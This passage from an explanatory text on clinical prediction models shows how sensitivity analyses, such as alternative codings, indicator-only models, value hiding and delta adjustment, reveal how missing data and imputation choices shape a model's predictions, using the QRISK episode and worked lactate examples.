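When patients with a missing stage are coded as low-risk, the model catches 467 more deaths than the rule does. When they are coded as high-risk, it catches only 142 more, although it also flags 126 fewer people. More than two thirds of its initial advantage therefore depended on coding a missing stage as low-risk. Sensitivity analyses should cover both the model and the method it is compared with.

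Trying several codings tempts researchers to publish whichever scores best on the test patients, which would overstate the model's performance. It is better to name the main coding in advance and report the others beside it, as Çınar and Adalı did.

### Coefficients and curves that look wrong

Sometimes refitting a model exposes a mistake in the imputation. In 2007, Julia Hippisley-Cox and colleagues published the first version of the QRISK calculator, using multiple imputation to fill in cholesterol results that many patients lacked. In the resulting model, the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL ("good") cholesterol was almost unrelated to cardiovascular disease, which contradicted decades of research. The team later reported a clear relation among patients with complete data, and a similar one in the full data after improving the imputation. In 2009, Jonathan Sterne and colleagues used the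 episode to warn other researchers about the pitfalls of multiple imputation.

Ratios are easy to distort this way. A patient with a total cholesterol of 5 and an HDL of 1.25 has a ratio of 4. If software imputes the HDL separately and draws 0.05, the ratio becomes 100, and a few such values can flatten a fitted line much as the code 99 did in the lactate example. The AUROC may barely change, because age alone ranks patients fairly well by cardiovascular risk. A coefficient that any cardiologist would have found odd revealed the fault. This check therefore depends on the reader knowing what coefficient to expect, which nobody would for a new biomarker.

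For models with dozens of predictors, Chen and colleagues automated part of this inspection. Their detector looks for spikes like the dip that filling with the average left in the P/F curve, by measuring how sharply each curve bends at each point. When the points are evenly spaced, the measure is proportional to

score on the left + score on the right − 2 × score in the middle

Scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4 give 1.5, while the smooth sequence 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 gives 0. An outlier-detection program then picks out roughly the most extreme 5% of points across all the curves, and the detector raises a warning if any of those points contains a predictor's average. The detector flagged 4 of 13 predictors in the intensive-care data, including heart rate, whose spike the researchers had not noticed by eye.

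The program always selects roughly the same share of points, so a warning means that a bend is unusual for this model but doesn't show that it harms patients. Nor does a curve without a spike prove that the model is safe, because more elaborate imputation doesn't produce a spike at the average. For such methods, Chen and colleagues add a large number to every imputed value before training, so that imputed and measured values can't overlap, and subtract it again when they draw the curves. The P/F ratio then had two separate curves, and patients with imputed ratios had much lower risks than patients with the same measured ratios. This difference can mean that the imputed values are wrong, or that they are right and the doctors' decision not to measure carried extra information. In both cases, the model should treat the two groups differently.

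### Models with only the indicators, or with none

An analyst can test how much a model could learn from the gaps alone by removing every measurement and training it only on the indicators. In the lactate example, the indicator alone gives an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.72 when the model also has the lactate values. Most of the improvement over guessing comes from knowing whom the doctors tested, which is a bad sign for a hospital that wants to use the model to find patients its doctors overlooked.

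A high score here doesn't prove that the full model relies on the gaps, and a low score can be misleading too. On the ward in the earlier example, where untested patients were at lower risk, the indicator alone gives an AUROC of about 0.71. In the emergency department, where they were at higher risk, it gives 0.67. Pooling the two departments gives an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, even though the gaps are informative in each. The check is therefore best run separately for each ward or clinic.

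The opposite check is to remove the indicators and see how much accuracy the model loses. If the fill value also identifies the gaps, as −1 does, the analyst has to replace it with realistic values too, as Kavaklı and Tek did with their random draws. If the model loses little accuracy, as in the SEER study, where the difference was under 0.005, a cautious hospital can drop the indicators. But this check measures only how much the gaps help the model while doctors' habits stay the same. If those habits change, a model that relies on the gaps could lose more accuracy than it gained from them.

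### Hiding and revealing values

Researchers can estimate that damage by deliberately changing the test data, as Groenwold did with simulated patients. A hospital can do the same with its own records, at least to test the effect of more missing data, by hiding values that it has.

If the lactate analyser is out of order half the time, a random half of the tested patients will have no result. The model treats these 200 people like patients whose doctors saw no need for a test and gives each of them a 5% risk. It predicts 10 deaths among them when 40 occur. Across all 1,000 patients, it predicts 80 deaths instead of 110, and the AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.60. The hospital can measure this effect before the model goes live by hiding a random half of the results. It could also hide results by ward, by time of day or for one group of patients, depending on which failures it considers likely.

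Revealing values is harder, since nobody knows what an untested patient's lactate would have been. The analyst can enter a guess and set the indicator to 0. The earlier example of universal testing assumed a lactate of 2 for all 600 untested patients, and the model predicted 60 deaths when 30 occurred. If one in ten has a lactate of 4 instead, it predicts 72, so it predicts far too many deaths under both guesses. Restricting the check to patients who have results doesn't solve the problem, because doctors chose them for testing. A short trial in which everyone on one ward has the lactate test would answer the question properly, though the ward would need enough patients for the deaths to be informative.

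### Shifting the imputed values

Multiple imputation and its relatives usually assume that an untested patient resembles a tested patient with the same recorded data. Delta adjustment shows how much depends on this. The analyst adds a fixed amount δ to every imputed value,

adjusted value = imputed value + δ

then refits the model and repeats this for a range of δ. Measured values stay as they are. The tipping point is the smallest shift that changes the conclusion.

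In the lactate data there are no other predictors, so the natural imputed value is the tested patients' average, 3. Suppose a senior doctor sees everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The table gives the results of fitting a straight line without an indicator. (A full analysis would add δ to random draws in each of, say, 20 completed datasets, but the principle is the same.)

| δ | Imputed lactate | Risk with no test | Risk at lactate 2 | Risk at lactate 4 | Patients she sees |
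|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 800 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 200 |
| −1.0 | 2.0 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 200 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 400 |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 4.4% | 12.6% | 29.1% | 400 |

With no shift (δ = 0), she sees all the untested patients. A shift of about −0.2 removes all 600 from her list, and a shift of −1.5 adds the patients with a lactate of 2. The next step is to ask doctors whether such shifts are believable. Lactate values up to about 2 are normal, and these doctors skip the test when they are not worried, so an average of 1.5 among untested patients is credible. A conclusion that holds only at δ = 0 is therefore weak. The hospital could have ignored the problem if the list had changed only at δ = +4, because the untested patients would then have to be sicker than nearly everyone with a result.

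For a yes/no predictor, the analyst adds δ to the log-odds instead. If imputation gives a patient a 30% chance of having diabetes, a δ of 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the chance to 46%. A very large positive δ fills every gap with a yes, and a very large negative δ fills every gap with a no, so best-case and worst-case filling are the two extremes of this method.

The method also works for a single patient. Suppose the log-odds of a heart attack for the 58-year-old woman with no cholesterol result are −4.2 + 0.35 × cholesterol, and the imputed value is 5.2 mmol/L. Her predicted risk is 8.5%. It would reach 10% if her true cholesterol were about 0.5 mmol/L higher, which is well within normal variation between people. If her practice offers treatment at 10%, it should measure her cholesterol before deciding.

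The analyst cannot estimate the right δ from the data, so should agree a plausible range with clinicians before seeing the results. The range may differ between hospitals or groups of patients, and each incomplete predictor needs its own shift, so the analysis soon becomes unwieldy when there are several. In an ordinary linear or logistic model with a missing indicator and no interactions, the indicator's coefficient absorbs any constant shift, so changing δ does not change the predictions. An analyst could therefore report perfectly stable predictions from such a model without having learned anything about the missing values.

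### When the checks agree

Begum, Parikh and colleagues combine these methods in a common way in their July 2026 study protocol, *Physical measures of physical functioning as prognostic factors in predicting outcomes*. They plan to recruit 156 adults with neck pain and predict their pain and disability a year later, and they expect to lose about a fifth of the patients before then. They will use multiple imputation on the assumption that values are missing at random, cite Little's test in support of that assumption, and compare the results with those from patients who have complete data.

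Neither step can confirm the assumption. A significant result in Little's test is evidence that the gaps are not completely random, but they could still be either "at random" or "not at random". A non-significant result may only mean that 156 people are too few to detect a pattern. The test also uses only recorded values. If people in severe pain stop answering, and nothing recorded earlier distinguishes them from the rest, the test could still give a non-significant result, even in a very large study.

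Comparing imputed with complete data has the same weakness. Suppose that 125 participants return and report an average pain of 3 out of 10, while the 31 who don't return have an average of 6 but looked like everyone else at the start. The complete data give an average of 3. Imputation is based on the same 125 people, so it fills the gaps with values around 3 and also gives an average of about 3. The true average is 3.6. The two methods agree because they share an error, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is correct. Adding 3 to the imputed scores, a delta adjustment, would give the correct average, and testing a few such shifts would add little work to the protocol.

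Disagreement between the two methods is easier to notice but doesn't show which one is wrong. In the QRISK episode, the results from complete records were closer to the truth. In other datasets, dropping patients with incomplete records removes the sickest people, and the imputed results are better. To decide between them, the analyst has to go back to why the data are missing.

Similar totals can also hide different decisions about individual patients. In the SEER study, gradient boosting flagged 10,309 of the patients from 2022 and logistic regression flagged 10,246, a difference of 63. The models could have disagreed on only those 63 patients, or gradient boosting alone could have flagged 400 patients and logistic regression alone another 337. Çınar and Adalı found that the two models ranked patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988, so they probably disagreed on a modest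 number. Two codings of the same missing data also need to be compared patient by patient, because the coding determines whether a doctor calls in the patients who change category.
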